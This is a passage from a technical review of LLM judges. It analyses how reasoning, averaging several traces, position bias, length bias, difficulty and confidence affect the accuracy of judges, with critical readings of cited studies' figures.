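$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid Z)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z])$$

Part of a judge's uncertainty remains after it has written one reasoning trace, and reasoning makes this part small. The rest is disagreement between traces, which shows up only when the judge writes more than one.

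In the example of answers A and B, suppose each trace ends in a single score, and each score appears as often as the original probabilities imply. With one trace per answer, B scores higher 41.5% of the time, ties 36.5% of the time, and loses 22% of the time. With eight traces per answer, B ranks above A about 73% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take nearly 40 traces per answer.

Jedidi and colleagues averaged the scores from eight traces of their largest reasoning reranker. About 20% of its scores then fell between 0.1 and 0.9. Its result on BRIGHT rose from 27.8 to 30.7, nearly matching the standard reranker's 31.0. On MS MARCO it rose only from 57.4 to 59.2, still below the standard reranker's 62.4. The jammed-finger passage scored 0.877, about the average expected if seven of the eight traces called it relevant. When every trace ends in a firm yes or no, averaging eight of them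 produces scores clustered around nine levels, which is coarse for ranking 100 passages.

Averaging also only helps if the traces disagree. At temperature 0, the judge would write essentially the same trace each time. Even with sampling, the average will stay extreme if every trace favors the same side. Taking a majority vote discards the spread again, because a five-to-three split produces the same verdict as a unanimous one.

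Averaging one reasoned score with one direct score uses less compute. Chegini and colleagues did this for QwQ-32B. On questions about Covid research, with false alarms limited to 1%, the judge caught 26.6% of unfaithful answers without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% with the average. The direct score can still rank cases that get nearly the same score with reasoning. In the example, answers A and B would receive about 3.70 and 3.85.

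A judge could also reason once about what a good answer needs, then score each response without further reasoning. *QReason* (2026) takes a similar approach to search queries, and it improved three rerankers on BRIGHT by 1.05 to 2.43 points compared with using the original query. This result does not test whether the approach works for judges.

Averaging a few reasoned verdicts is enough when reasoning makes the judge much more accurate, its traces disagree mainly on borderline cases, and the differences in quality are large. A majority vote may be enough to judge whether a sum is correct. A developer who needs to rank many similar responses or meet a strict limit on false alarms should also test the direct score, alone and combined with a reasoned one. On BRIGHT, the standard reranker did slightly better with a single label per passage than the reasoning reranker did with eight traces.

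## How reasoning changes position and length bias

Averaging several reasoned verdicts evens out chance differences between reasoning traces, but it cannot correct an error that every trace shares, such as position bias or length bias. A judge has position bias if it favors a response because of where it appears in the prompt, whether earlier or later. It has length bias, or verbosity bias, if it favors a longer response when the extra text adds nothing useful. Length bias can also favor the shorter response.

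### How researchers measure the two biases

To test for position bias, a researcher shows the judge the same pair of responses in both orders. The verdict is consistent if the judge prefers the same response both times; otherwise, the judge has picked the same position twice. To test for length bias, the researcher pads one response without adding content and counts how often the verdict shifts towards it. Padding a response without improving it is hard, because a model asked to lengthen it may also make the explanation better, and the judge would then be right to prefer it.

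Random errors also lower a judge's consistency, so low consistency does not prove position bias. Suppose one judge picks the better response 80% of the time in either order, and its errors are random and independent. It gives the same verdict in both orders on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs. A second judge that decides 68% of pairs on their content and always picks the first response in the rest is equally consistent, but only this second judge has a position bias.

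One way to tell the random judge from the biased judge is to show each pair twice in the same order. The random judge will again change 32% of its verdicts, while the biased judge will change none. The other way is to swap the order and look at the pairs where the verdict changes. In those pairs, the random judge picks the first position both times about as often as it picks the second both times, whereas the biased judge always picks the first.

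*BayesJudge* (2026) reports this direction for three judges of news summaries. When order decided the verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position both times on 794 pairs and the first on 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the second on 68 pairs and the first on 38. Chance should favor each position about equally often, so it could account for up to 76 of DeepSeek's 106 pairs but almost none of Claude's.

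### Why reasoning could help or hurt

When two responses look equally good, a judge that answers at once may choose by position or length. If it first works through the question, it may find a difference in content on which to base its verdict, so reasoning should weaken both biases.

But a long trace can also strengthen a bias. The judge has to discuss one response before the other, and it may treat the first as the standard or remember the second more clearly. It can justify preferring the longer response by calling it "more thorough". Since reasoning tends to push a judge's probabilities towards 0 or 1, it could turn a slight lean towards one position into a firm verdict.

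### More consistent verdicts from a small judge

Jayarao and colleagues' results support the first expectation. They changed something that should not affect the verdict in 1,000 RewardBench cases and measured how often their Qwen3-4B judge kept its verdict.

| Change to the prompt | Consistency without reasoning | Consistency with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two responses swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
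| Claim that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| One response attributed to "Qwen3", "ChatGPT" or a "Human Expert" | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| One response attributed to a member of a demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Worse response made longer by another model | 73.9% | 83.5% |

The length test covers only difficult chat, mathematics and code, while the other rows average all four RewardBench categories. The improvement has exceptions, although the paper says it holds across every bias and category. Consistency on difficult chat fell from 85.7% to 83.7% when the prompt attributed a response to a named source, and consistency on ordinary chat stayed at 95.3% when the order changed.

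The judge sampled its words at random, so these figures mix bias with chance. The test with an irrelevant sentence gives a rough estimate of how many verdicts change by chance. In mathematics and code, without reasoning, swapping the order changed 23.6% of verdicts and adding the sentence changed 15.6%, so order seems to have had an effect beyond chance. With reasoning, the figures were 3.6% and 3.4%, and chance could explain nearly all of the remaining changes.

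Some of the gain in consistency also follows from the gain in accuracy. If the judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped, one of the two verdicts is wrong, so a judge that is rarely wrong cannot change its verdict often. If accuracy in these 1,000 cases matched accuracy on the full benchmark, pairs with changed verdicts accounted for 51% of the judge's errors in mathematics and code without reasoning and 46% with it, while on difficult chat their share rose from 34% to 47%. Reasoning made errors rarer, but the remaining errors were not clearly less dependent on order.

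### Do reasoning models favor the later response?

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) reach a less favorable conclusion in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, reporting that reasoning models consistently favor the later response. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without built-in reasoning. They also compared a Llama 3.3 model trained on R1's output with the ordinary Llama 3.3. The judges chose between two responses in four sets of preference pairs, with the preferred response first in one condition and second in the other.

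| Dataset | R1, preferred response first | R1, second | V3, preferred response first | V3, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 60% | 85% | 39% | 93% |
| Orca-DPO | 71% | 82% | 59% | 91% |
| Py-DPO | 76% | 79% | 61% | 93% |
| Truthy-DPO | 73% | 78% | 59% | 79% |

R1 favours the second position, but V3 favours it more on every dataset. On Emerton-DPO, the gap between the two positions is 25 points for R1 and 54 for V3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that V3 shows a similar pattern and suggest that the two models share training data. By that explanation, the bias is a trait of the DeepSeek family, and R1's smaller gaps could even mean that reasoning weakens it.

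However, some of V3's figures cannot be right. On Py-DPO, its accuracy rose by 19 points from the baseline when the preferred response came second, yet the paper reports that 93% of its verdicts stayed the same. If only 7% changed, accuracy could have risen by at most 7 points. The figures for Orca-DPO and Truthy-DPO contain similar conflicts, and V3's accuracy with the preferred response first on Truthy-DPO is 59% in one table and 69% in another. Only the Emerton-DPO figures pass this check, and they show the largest difference between R1 and V3.

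The Llama pair gives the paper's claim more support. On Emerton-DPO, ordinary Llama scored 90% with the preferred response first and 65% with it second. The version trained on R1's output scored 61% and 72%, so its bias had shifted to the later position, though the gap was smaller. But on Orca-DPO, the reasoning version scored slightly higher with the preferred response first (73% against 68%). Training on R1's output may also have given it a DeepSeek tendency that has little to do with reasoning.

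The models also answered multiple-choice questions with ten options, a task closer to solving problems than to judging responses. On chemistry questions, V3 scored 57% when the right answer came first and 37% when it came last, the opposite of its lean on preference pairs. R1 scored 92% and 91%. A model's lean towards one position can therefore depend on the task, and it is hard to detect when the model nearly always knows the answer.

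When the researchers added a statement that most people preferred the wrong response, reasoning models usually lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts. The paper nevertheless concludes that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this social pressure. R1's accuracy on Emerton-DPO fell by 36 points, from 73% to 37%, while V3's fell by 45. R1 also lost less than V3 on the other three datasets, and the reasoning version of Llama lost less than ordinary Llama on three of the four. GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, lost only 4 to 11 points, so the choice of model family mattered more than whether the model reasoned.

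### Phrases that imitate reflection

Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models favour later responses because they learn from texts that begin with tentative thoughts and end with an answer. The models may therefore read the first response as part of the thinking and the second as the conclusion. To test this, the researchers inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. They report that the phrase moved verdicts towards the later response, an effect they call "superficial reflection bias".

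V3 showed a similar pattern, so the effect is not specific to reasoning models. The judge may simply be penalizing the first response for the stray "wait" directly after it, rather than treating the phrase as reflection. In another experiment from the same paper, an irrelevant sentence inside the preferred response cut R1's accuracy on Emerton-DPO from 68% to 56%, while one inside the other response raised it to 82%. The judge apparently penalized whichever response contained the sentence. Placing a neutral sentence in the same spot as the "wait" would distinguish the two explanations.

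Asking a judge to reflect on its own bias did not reliably reduce it either. On Truthy-DPO, R1 scored 74% when the preferred response came first and 78% when it came second. These scores became 75% and 76% with an instruction to give every position equal attention, 72% and 80% with a general instruction to check its reasoning for bias, and 62% and 78% with five worked examples. Differences of a few points may be due to chance.

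### Length bias depends on the judge

A more recent paper, by Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measures both biases in five judges, although the tests date from April to June 2025 and newer models have replaced most of them. For length, each judge compared 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, with expanded versions averaging 178 words. The expansions added no new facts, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is

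$$b = P(\text{prefers longer}) - P(\text{prefers shorter})$$

which is 0 for a judge without length bias and 1 for a judge that always picks the longer answer. The baseline prompt asked for a verdict with brief reasoning, and a second prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.

| Judge | Length bias, baseline | Length bias, step by step | Accuracy on adversarial pairs, baseline | Accuracy on adversarial pairs, step by step |
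|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 74.0% | 87.0% |

At baseline, the Gemini and Llama judges favored longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly favored shorter ones. Step-by-step analysis moved four of the five judges towards the longer answer. With 50 pairs, a shift of 0.02 can come from a single tie becoming a vote for the longer answer, so the changes for Llama and Gemini Flash are tiny. GPT-4o's shift of 0.30 is harder to dismiss.

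Part of the shift may come from judges giving fewer ties when they reason. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels, Claude's ties fell from 98 at baseline to 14 with step-by-step analysis. A judge that has to choose between two equally good answers may choose by length. But this cannot explain GPT-4o's result, because its ties on the same pairs rose from 14 to 42.

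Written reasoning can also improve verdicts. On the adversarial pairs, which each contain a clearly better response and a worse one with superficial appeal, step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy by 13 points, a statistically significant gain. Three other judges gained 3 to 4 points, which could be due to chance. Step-by-step analysis also reduced Claude's preference for formatted text over plain prose with the same content, from 0.68 to 0.49 on the same kind of scale. The same kind of reasoning can therefore reduce a judge's bias toward formatting while increasing its bias toward length.

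Judges are sometimes right to favor a longer answer. Soumik also cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. But the complete version always came first, so any bias towards the first position would have raised these percentages.

An earlier analysis of the length test confused position bias with length bias. It treated the first answer in each pair as the longer one, but the second was longer in 16 of the 50 pairs. The revised figures are based on which answer was longer in each pair. The paper still includes a statement that all the judges preferred shorter answers, but its tables contradict it.

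The paper concludes that position bias has become negligible. When the judges compared two identical responses, their position-bias scores were at most 0.04. But a judge can see that two texts are identical and declare a tie, so this test is weak evidence about responses that differ. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro declared 12 ties in 400 pairs at baseline, and 54 when a verdict had to hold in both orders. The new ties replaced 34 verdicts for the first response and 8 for the second, which suggests that order still mattered and this judge favored the first position.

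### People share some of these biases

AI judges are usually tested against human preferences, but people may favor length too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people decide detective cases after reading a debate between two language models. Making one side's argument wordier moved verdicts towards that side by 11.1 points, but the effect was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3). The longer version also contained another supporting reason, so participants may have responded to that as well as to the length.

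The participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second. The gap could reflect a strong position bias, or some cases may have been harder to solve. The study can't separate the two because it used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story, so each figure comes from a different pair of stories.

If people prefer longer answers, a judge can agree with them more often by sharing their bias. Agreement with human labels would therefore not be enough to tell whether reasoning had made the judge fairer.

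### Does more reasoning effort change the bias?

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether a judge's bias keeps changing as it reasons more. It studies a kind of position bias that can arise when a judge grades a single response. If the prompt lists what each score from 1 to 5 means, the judge may favor whichever score comes first or last in the list.

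The researchers rotated the list of scores so that each score appeared equally often in every position. A judge without position bias would then pick each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B picked it 11.5% of the time and the last position 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B's bias score fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

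Two other experiments varied effort on decisions other than judging responses. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 two-option dilemmas, 40 times each at every effort level. Higher effort increased the share of runs with visible reasoning from 0% to 21.8%, but the model's tendency to choose by position did not change. Most runs still had no visible reasoning, so this was a weak test of whether reasoning changes position bias.

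In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) used 30 business scenarios to test seven models for six biases known from human psychology, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways a judgment. The models made 12,350 decisions, with reasoning limits of up to 8,192 tokens. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned longer. Asking the model to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced bias in all five anchoring scenarios, though five are too few for a firm conclusion.

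The token limits also did not reliably indicate how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens on average whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% of its responses. An experiment on judges would have to record the actual length of each trace, or it might find no effect of reasoning effort only because the effort never changed.

### What swapping and averaging can remove

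A simple formula shows which errors each method can remove. Let $m$ be how strongly a judge favors response X over response Y:

$$m = q + \beta s + \lambda \ell + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the difference in quality as the judge sees it, $\beta$ is the judge's position bias, and $s$ is 1 if X comes first and −1 if it comes second. The length bias is $\lambda$, $\ell$ is how much longer X is than Y, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation.

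Averaging many traces in one order shrinks the noise $\varepsilon$ but leaves both biases in place. Averaging over both orders cancels the position term $\beta s$, because $s$ changes sign when the responses are swapped. The length term $\lambda \ell$ remains, because swapping the responses doesn't change which one is longer. The position term cancels exactly only if position has the same effect in both orders.

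Averaging a judge's results over both orders works better with probabilities than with firm verdicts. Suppose a judge without reasoning gives X a 70% chance of being better when X comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 55%, so X wins narrowly despite the bias. If reasoning pushes those probabilities to 99% and 1%, the average is 50%, which cancels the bias but no longer shows the small difference in quality.

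Averaging the results over both orders can also hide position bias. If a judge always picks the first response, each response wins half the time, as if the judge found them equally good. A developer has to look at the results for each order separately to tell these cases apart.

Many developers accept a verdict only if it holds in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. In Soumik's tests, this raised agreement with people by 1 to 5 points on MT-Bench, where people had called 24% of the pairs ties. It lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11 points on the adversarial pairs, which always have a better response. On those pairs, a judge that is right in one order and wrong in the other would average 50% if each order counted separately, but it scores zero when the disagreement is recorded as a tie. Much of the loss therefore comes from the scoring rule, and a third verdict might recover some of it.

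When a judge grades single responses against a list of scores, changing the order of the list serves the same purpose as swapping the two responses in a pairwise comparison. For judges that benefited, Xu and colleagues found that about three orderings gave two thirds of the improvement from ten. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Agreement with human scores improved mainly for strongly biased judges, since removing a small bias leaves the judge's other errors in place.

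Length bias needs a different remedy. A developer can compare responses of similar length, or estimate the effect of length from padded pairs and subtract it from the judge's scores. The estimate should come from the same judge and reasoning prompt, since GPT-4o's length bias rose from almost nothing to 0.26 when only the prompt changed. Averaging judges from different families helps only if some favor longer answers and others favor shorter ones. Averaging the five judges in *Judging the Judges* would still leave a bias toward longer answers of 0.18 at baseline and 0.30 with step-by-step analysis.

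## Difficulty and confidence as predictors of harm

A developer who knew which verdicts longer reasoning would make wrong could skip it for those cases. The flip accounting gives a first rule for finding them. Reasoning lowers accuracy whenever first-verdict accuracy $p$ is above the break-even point $r/(r+d)$, where $r$ is the share of wrong first verdicts it corrects and $d$ the share of right ones it loses. At the rates used earlier, 30% and 5%, that point is about 86%. Suppose a judge's first verdicts are right in 97% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. In 100 easy cases, reasoning corrects about 1 wrong verdict and loses about 5 right ones. In 100 hard cases, it corrects 12 and loses 3. Reasoning therefore lowers the judge's accuracy on the easy cases, even though the judge keeps 95% of its right verdicts in both groups.

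The best support for the rule comes from the mathematics results in *SLMJury*, where reasoning made the initially most accurate judges less accurate and the initially least accurate judges more accurate. But these results compare different judges. A developer who uses the rule to sort a single judge's cases has to assume that $r$ and $d$ are the same for easy and hard cases.

### Do flip rates stay constant?

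The case-by-case results that Jayarao and colleagues published for Qwen3-4B on RewardBench allow a rough check. The table gives the flip rates they imply.

| Category | First-verdict accuracy | Wrong verdicts repaired ($r$) | Right verdicts lost ($d$) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.2% | 56% | 1.9% | 96.7% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 39% | 3.2% | 92.4% |
| Reasoning | 81.6% | 90% | 2.1% | 97.7% |
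| Difficult chat | 60.3% | 57% | 6.6% | 89.5% |

The judge changed right verdicts to wrong ones more than three times as often on difficult chat as on ordinary chat. Pooling the four categories equally gives a break-even accuracy of 95.0%, which implies that reasoning would slightly lower accuracy on ordinary chat. Reasoning instead raised it by about a point, because the judge's right verdicts on easy cases were less likely than average to be overturned.

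Part of this pattern is probably chance, since a judge that is nearly undecided about a hard case will often change its verdict between any two runs. The categories differ in subject as well as difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues report in *When More Thinking Hurts* that when models solve problems, longer reasoning starts to reduce accuracy sooner on easy problems than on hard ones. On MATH-500, which grades its problems from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest), accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on level 1 and 7,500 on level 5. Changes from a right answer to a wrong one began to outnumber changes from wrong to right at 2,000 tokens on levels 1 and 2, and at 8,000 on level 5.

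The paper concludes that easier problems are more susceptible to overthinking. The balance of gains and losses is worse on easier problems, but it would be worse even if flip rates were the same at every difficulty. The ratio of harmful to helpful flips is $pd/((1-p)r)$. At the rates above, it is 5.4 when first-verdict accuracy is 97% and 0.25 when it is 60%. An early crossover therefore doesn't show that right answers to easy problems are more likely to flip.

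The flip counts in *When More Thinking Hurts* also contradict the paper's description of them. According to the paper, each count covers every change from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts shouldn't increase as the starting budget rises. But it lists 31 harmful flips from 1,000 tokens onwards and 79 from 12,000 onwards. The budgets at which accuracy peaked are safer evidence because they don't depend on these counts.

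### Task type

Task type is the predictor with the most direct evidence. Several studies compared judges with and without reasoning on the same cases and found that reasoning helped greatly in mathematics and code but helped little or made verdicts worse elsewhere.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* also shows that some of the harm can be predicted from the text alone. A small network used numerical summaries of the question and the two responses to decide which cases the judge should reason about. On new cases from the sources the network had trained on, this often gave higher accuracy than reasoning about every case, which is possible only if the network skipped some cases where reasoning would have turned a right verdict into a wrong one. On three benchmarks it had not trained on, the network still did better than choosing cases at random. However, it may have learned little more than to recognize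 mathematics and code.

### Difficulty for the judge

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of difficulty. The researchers used 15 models, most of them open, both to solve problems and to judge one another's solutions. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. The judges had no reference answers and wrote an explanation before each verdict. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by having every model attempt it 64 times and averaging the success rates.

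Difficulty mainly affected verdicts on correct answers. Judges accepted more of them as the problems got easier, but their rate of catching wrong answers showed no clear trend. According to the researchers, a judge tends to produce its own solution for comparison, and on a hard problem that solution is often wrong, so a correct answer looks like a mistake. In a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems contained such an error in the judge's own solution. Another language model, given the right answers, identified these errors.

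The experiment does not compare different amounts of reasoning, so it can show where verdicts are wrong but not whether reasoning made them wrong. The mechanism suggests that $d$ rises with difficulty, as it did between ordinary and difficult chat, because a judge that would accept a correct answer on a quick read may reject it after trying the problem and failing. But easy cases start with more right verdicts, so they could lose more in total even if each verdict is less likely to be lost. Which group is harmed more depends on how fast $d$ grows with difficulty and how many wrong verdicts reasoning can correct.

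A judge's own ability to solve problems helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where better solvers were steadily better judges. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy levelled off at around 65% (counting right and wrong answers equally) however good the solver was, and on hard problems in ordinary language some judges did worse than chance. First-verdict accuracy is low on such problems, which would favour reasoning under the break-even rule. But the rule also depends on the repair rate, $r$, which may be close to zero if a judge can neither solve the problem nor check the answer.

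The paper reports that the pattern for correct answers also holds for reasoning models. Extended reasoning helped overall and changed the pattern for wrong answers.

### Strength of the model under judgment

How hard an answer is to judge also depends on which model wrote it. In *Variation in Verification*, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so both models' errors came from the same set of problems.

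The weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic mistakes or gave no final answer. The stronger models tended to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so a judge that checks each step finds nothing wrong.

This can make a judge look better just as it becomes less useful. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers from either model. If the weaker model is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is about 82%. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy is about 87%, even though it catches only one wrong answer in six instead of two in three. With $r$ = 30% and $d$ = 5%, the stronger model's answers are past the break-even point, so reasoning lowers the judge's accuracy on them. Switching reasoning off would then raise accuracy a little, but the developer would lose the chance to catch the errors that matter most.

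The strength of the model being judged predicts false acceptance well. Whether it also predicts harm from reasoning is unknown, because no one has compared flip rates on answers from strong and weak models.

### Confidence in the first verdict

If a judge's confidence were accurate, a developer could apply the break-even rule to each case by accepting an immediate verdict when confidence was above $r/(r+d)$ and asking for reasoning when it was below.

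A judge's confidence can be read from the probabilities of the verdict words, as a pointwise reranker scores a passage. Another way is to ask for the verdict repeatedly and count how often the answers match. Nine matching verdicts out of ten suggest 90% confidence, but a judge that gives the same verdict 80% of the time will produce nine or more matches in 38% of such tests. A third way is to ask the judge to state its confidence as a number.

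Each method can measure confidence before or after reasoning, and the two measurements mean different things. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of general reasoning models, treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model is likely to solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether its answer is right. For a judge, the estimate before reasoning is a forecast of final accuracy. Someone deciding whether to skip reasoning also needs to know the accuracy of an immediate verdict (stop-now accuracy). A judge asked "how sure are you?" before it reasons could be estimating either final or stop-now accuracy.

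Judges' confidence also considerably overstates how often they are right, according to *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a judge reports 95% confidence on a group of cases but gets only 80% right. At the rates used above, reasoning would lower accuracy by 3.3 points if the judge were right 95% of the time, but would raise it by 2 points at the actual 80%. Trusting the judge's confidence would therefore mean skipping reasoning that helps.

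If a judge exaggerates its confidence consistently, rescaling can easily correct it. Correction is harder if confidence fails to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) tested this separation on judges that check claims against a document. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini.

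| Signal | News summaries | General facts | Scientific claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict word | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Length of the trace | 0.56 | 0.57 | Not reported |
| Five sampled reasoning paths | 0.65 | 0.58 | Not reported |
| Consistency within one trace | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The verdict probabilities were almost useless because at least 99.4% of them were above 0.999. The judge wrote its analysis before the verdict, so this resembles the narrowing that reasoning causes in scores, though the rigid output format may have contributed. For three Qwen3.5 judges the measure was between 0.32 and 0.49, so they tended to be more confident when wrong. On checks from Indeed, the jobs site behind the study, the measure ranged from 0.60 to 0.995, so verdict probabilities can work well on some tasks.

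The method in the last row of the table combines several features of a finished trace. One is the share of intermediate conclusions that agree with the verdict. If a judge finds six of ten claims unsupported and then rules that the summary is accurate, the score is 0.4. Other features measure whether the quotations in the trace occur in the document, and how often the judge uses hedges and negations. On the 500 news summaries where the researchers ran both methods, this one was barely better than sampling five paths (0.67 against 0.65), but it needed only one path.

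Qi and colleagues tested the combined score on cases they had not used to fit it. Weights fitted on general facts transferred to some extent, scoring 0.76 on Indeed's data and 0.62 on news summaries, but weights fitted on the other datasets transferred poorly.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses a simple probe to estimate a reasoning judge's confidence from its internal activations. It argues that methods designed for a single output word do not suit judges that write long responses.

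None of this work shows that confidence predicts harmful flips. A low score in *VERDI* indicates that the final verdict may be wrong, whether the judge started out wrong or became wrong while reasoning. A direct test would collect several immediate verdicts per case, sort the cases by how strongly those verdicts agree, and measure $r$ and $d$ in each group. The flip rates would have to come from fresh verdicts, because cases whose first verdicts agreed only by luck would otherwise seem to get worse when the judge reasoned.

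### Length of the trace

Most of the evidence on reasoning length concerns problem solving, where difficulty can explain both long traces and errors. With no forced reasoning budget, a 32-billion-parameter model in *When More Thinking Hurts* was 71.9% accurate on traces under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% accurate on traces over 12,000. The paper reports that 78% of the traces over 8,000 tokens came from problems at the two hardest levels.

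*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* partly separates length from difficulty by sampling ten responses to each question from two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. When the responses to each question were ranked by length, accuracy was highest somewhere between the shortest and the fourth shortest, depending on the model and the question set. The shortest response was correct for more than 60% of the questions.

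The gap between questions was much larger. On competition mathematics, wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. The cap was 8,000 tokens, so many of the wrong responses probably reached it before giving an answer.

The same study shows that length can rise with difficulty even when every response is correct. One model wrote an average of 1,691 tokens on competition questions that both models solved in all ten attempts, and 2,833 on harder ones that it always solved but the other model did not. Length fell again on the hardest questions. The model wrote 6,646 tokens on questions that it solved at least once and the other model never did, but only 5,846 on questions that neither ever solved. A moderate length can therefore mean that the question was easy or that it was far too hard.

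For judges, length is an even poorer sign of how much reasoning a case needs. Zhan and colleagues found that the median number of thinking tokens barely changed with the difficulty of the translation being judged. They appear to have measured difficulty by the human score, which is imperfect because a translation full of mistakes can be easy to fault. The exceptions were translations with very high or very low human scores. On those, the judges used more tokens when they agreed with the human scores than when they disagreed, the opposite of the pattern in problem solving. Rejecting verdicts with long traces would therefore have discarded the better ones.

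Length also varies between judges for reasons unrelated to the case. QwQ-32B used the most tokens of any judge in that study but was not the most accurate, so a threshold chosen for one judge would not suit another. The values for trace length in *VERDI*, 0.56 and 0.57, are also close to chance, though those traces were structured analyses rather than the long traces of a reasoning model.

### Words of reconsideration

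Phrases like "wait" or "actually" in a judge's reasoning may signal that it is about to abandon a correct verdict. *When More Thinking Hurts* searched for such phrases in the 312 traces that ran past 8,000 tokens without its model being forced to continue. It found at least one in 221 of them (71%) and reports that these traces had "12% lower accuracy" than the rest.

It is unclear from the paper whether this means 12 percentage points or 12% of the other group's accuracy. Accuracy across all 312 traces was about 49%, based on the paper's other figures, so a 12-point difference would mean roughly 45% with reconsideration and 57% without, while a 12% relative difference would mean about 47% and 53%. With only 91 traces in the smaller group, the 12-point difference would be on the edge of statistical significance, and the relative difference could easily be chance. Either way, the model may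 have reconsidered more often because the problem was hard.

The researchers also read 80 harmful flips. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In one, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then wrote that it might have overcounted and changed its answer to 198. In 16 it tried a second method and made a mistake, and in 10 the text became repetitive and incoherent. Explicit doubt is probably common in helpful flips too, since a model also has to reconsider when it corrects a mistake, but the researchers did not read a matching sample of those.

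The paper tests how well three signals predict harmful flips, using the 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful flips when the threshold is set to catch 80% of all harmful flips.

| Signal | Correlation with harmful flips | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation words | 0.71 | 64.2% |
| Changes in the provisional answer | 0.78 | 71.5% |
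| Falling confidence | 0.63 | 58.7% |
| All three combined | 0.82 | 76.3% |

The paper describes no separate test set for these apparently strong figures, and the flip counts behind them are doubtful. The best single signal is partly circular because a harmful flip is itself a change in the provisional answer. Similarly, the hesitation count may include the "Wait" that the researchers inserted to prolong the traces.

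### Which predictors have the best evidence?

The table separates predictors known before the judge reasons from the rest, because only those can help a developer decide whether to let the judge reason at all. Within each group, the ranking gives more weight to evidence from judges than from solvers, and more to comparisons of the same cases with and without reasoning than to correlations with errors. By that standard, the predictors known beforehand are better supported.

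| Known | Rank | Predictor | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 1 | Task type | Judges in both modes on the same cases, with some prediction on new benchmarks | Broad categories hide differences between cases |
| Before reasoning | 2 | Difficulty for the judge | Judges with high first-verdict accuracy lost accuracy in *SLMJury* | Flip rates vary, so no single break-even point fits every case |
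| Before reasoning | 3 | Strength of the model under judgment | Large effect on how many errors judges catch | No measurement of flips |
| Before reasoning | 4 | Confidence in the first verdict | Follows from the break-even rule | Overconfidence, and no test on flips |
| During or after reasoning | 1 | Consistency between steps and verdict | Judges, tested on held-out cases | Predicts wrong verdicts, not flips |
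| During or after reasoning | 2 | Changes in the provisional verdict | Strong correlation in one solver | Partly circular, with no separate test set |
| During or after reasoning | 3 | Length of the trace | Same-question comparisons in solvers | Close to guessing in the judges tested |
| During or after reasoning | 4 | Words of reconsideration | One solver | Common in most long traces, and probably in helpful flips too |

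## Judges and reward models trained by reinforcement learning to reason

Most of the judges discussed so far were general-purpose models prompted to judge. In 2025, several teams began using reinforcement learning to train judges to reason before giving a verdict. This training rewards the verdict, and the model learns which kinds of reasoning lead to rewarded verdicts. A judge can learn to check answers properly this way, but it can also learn to keep checking after there are no more errors to find.

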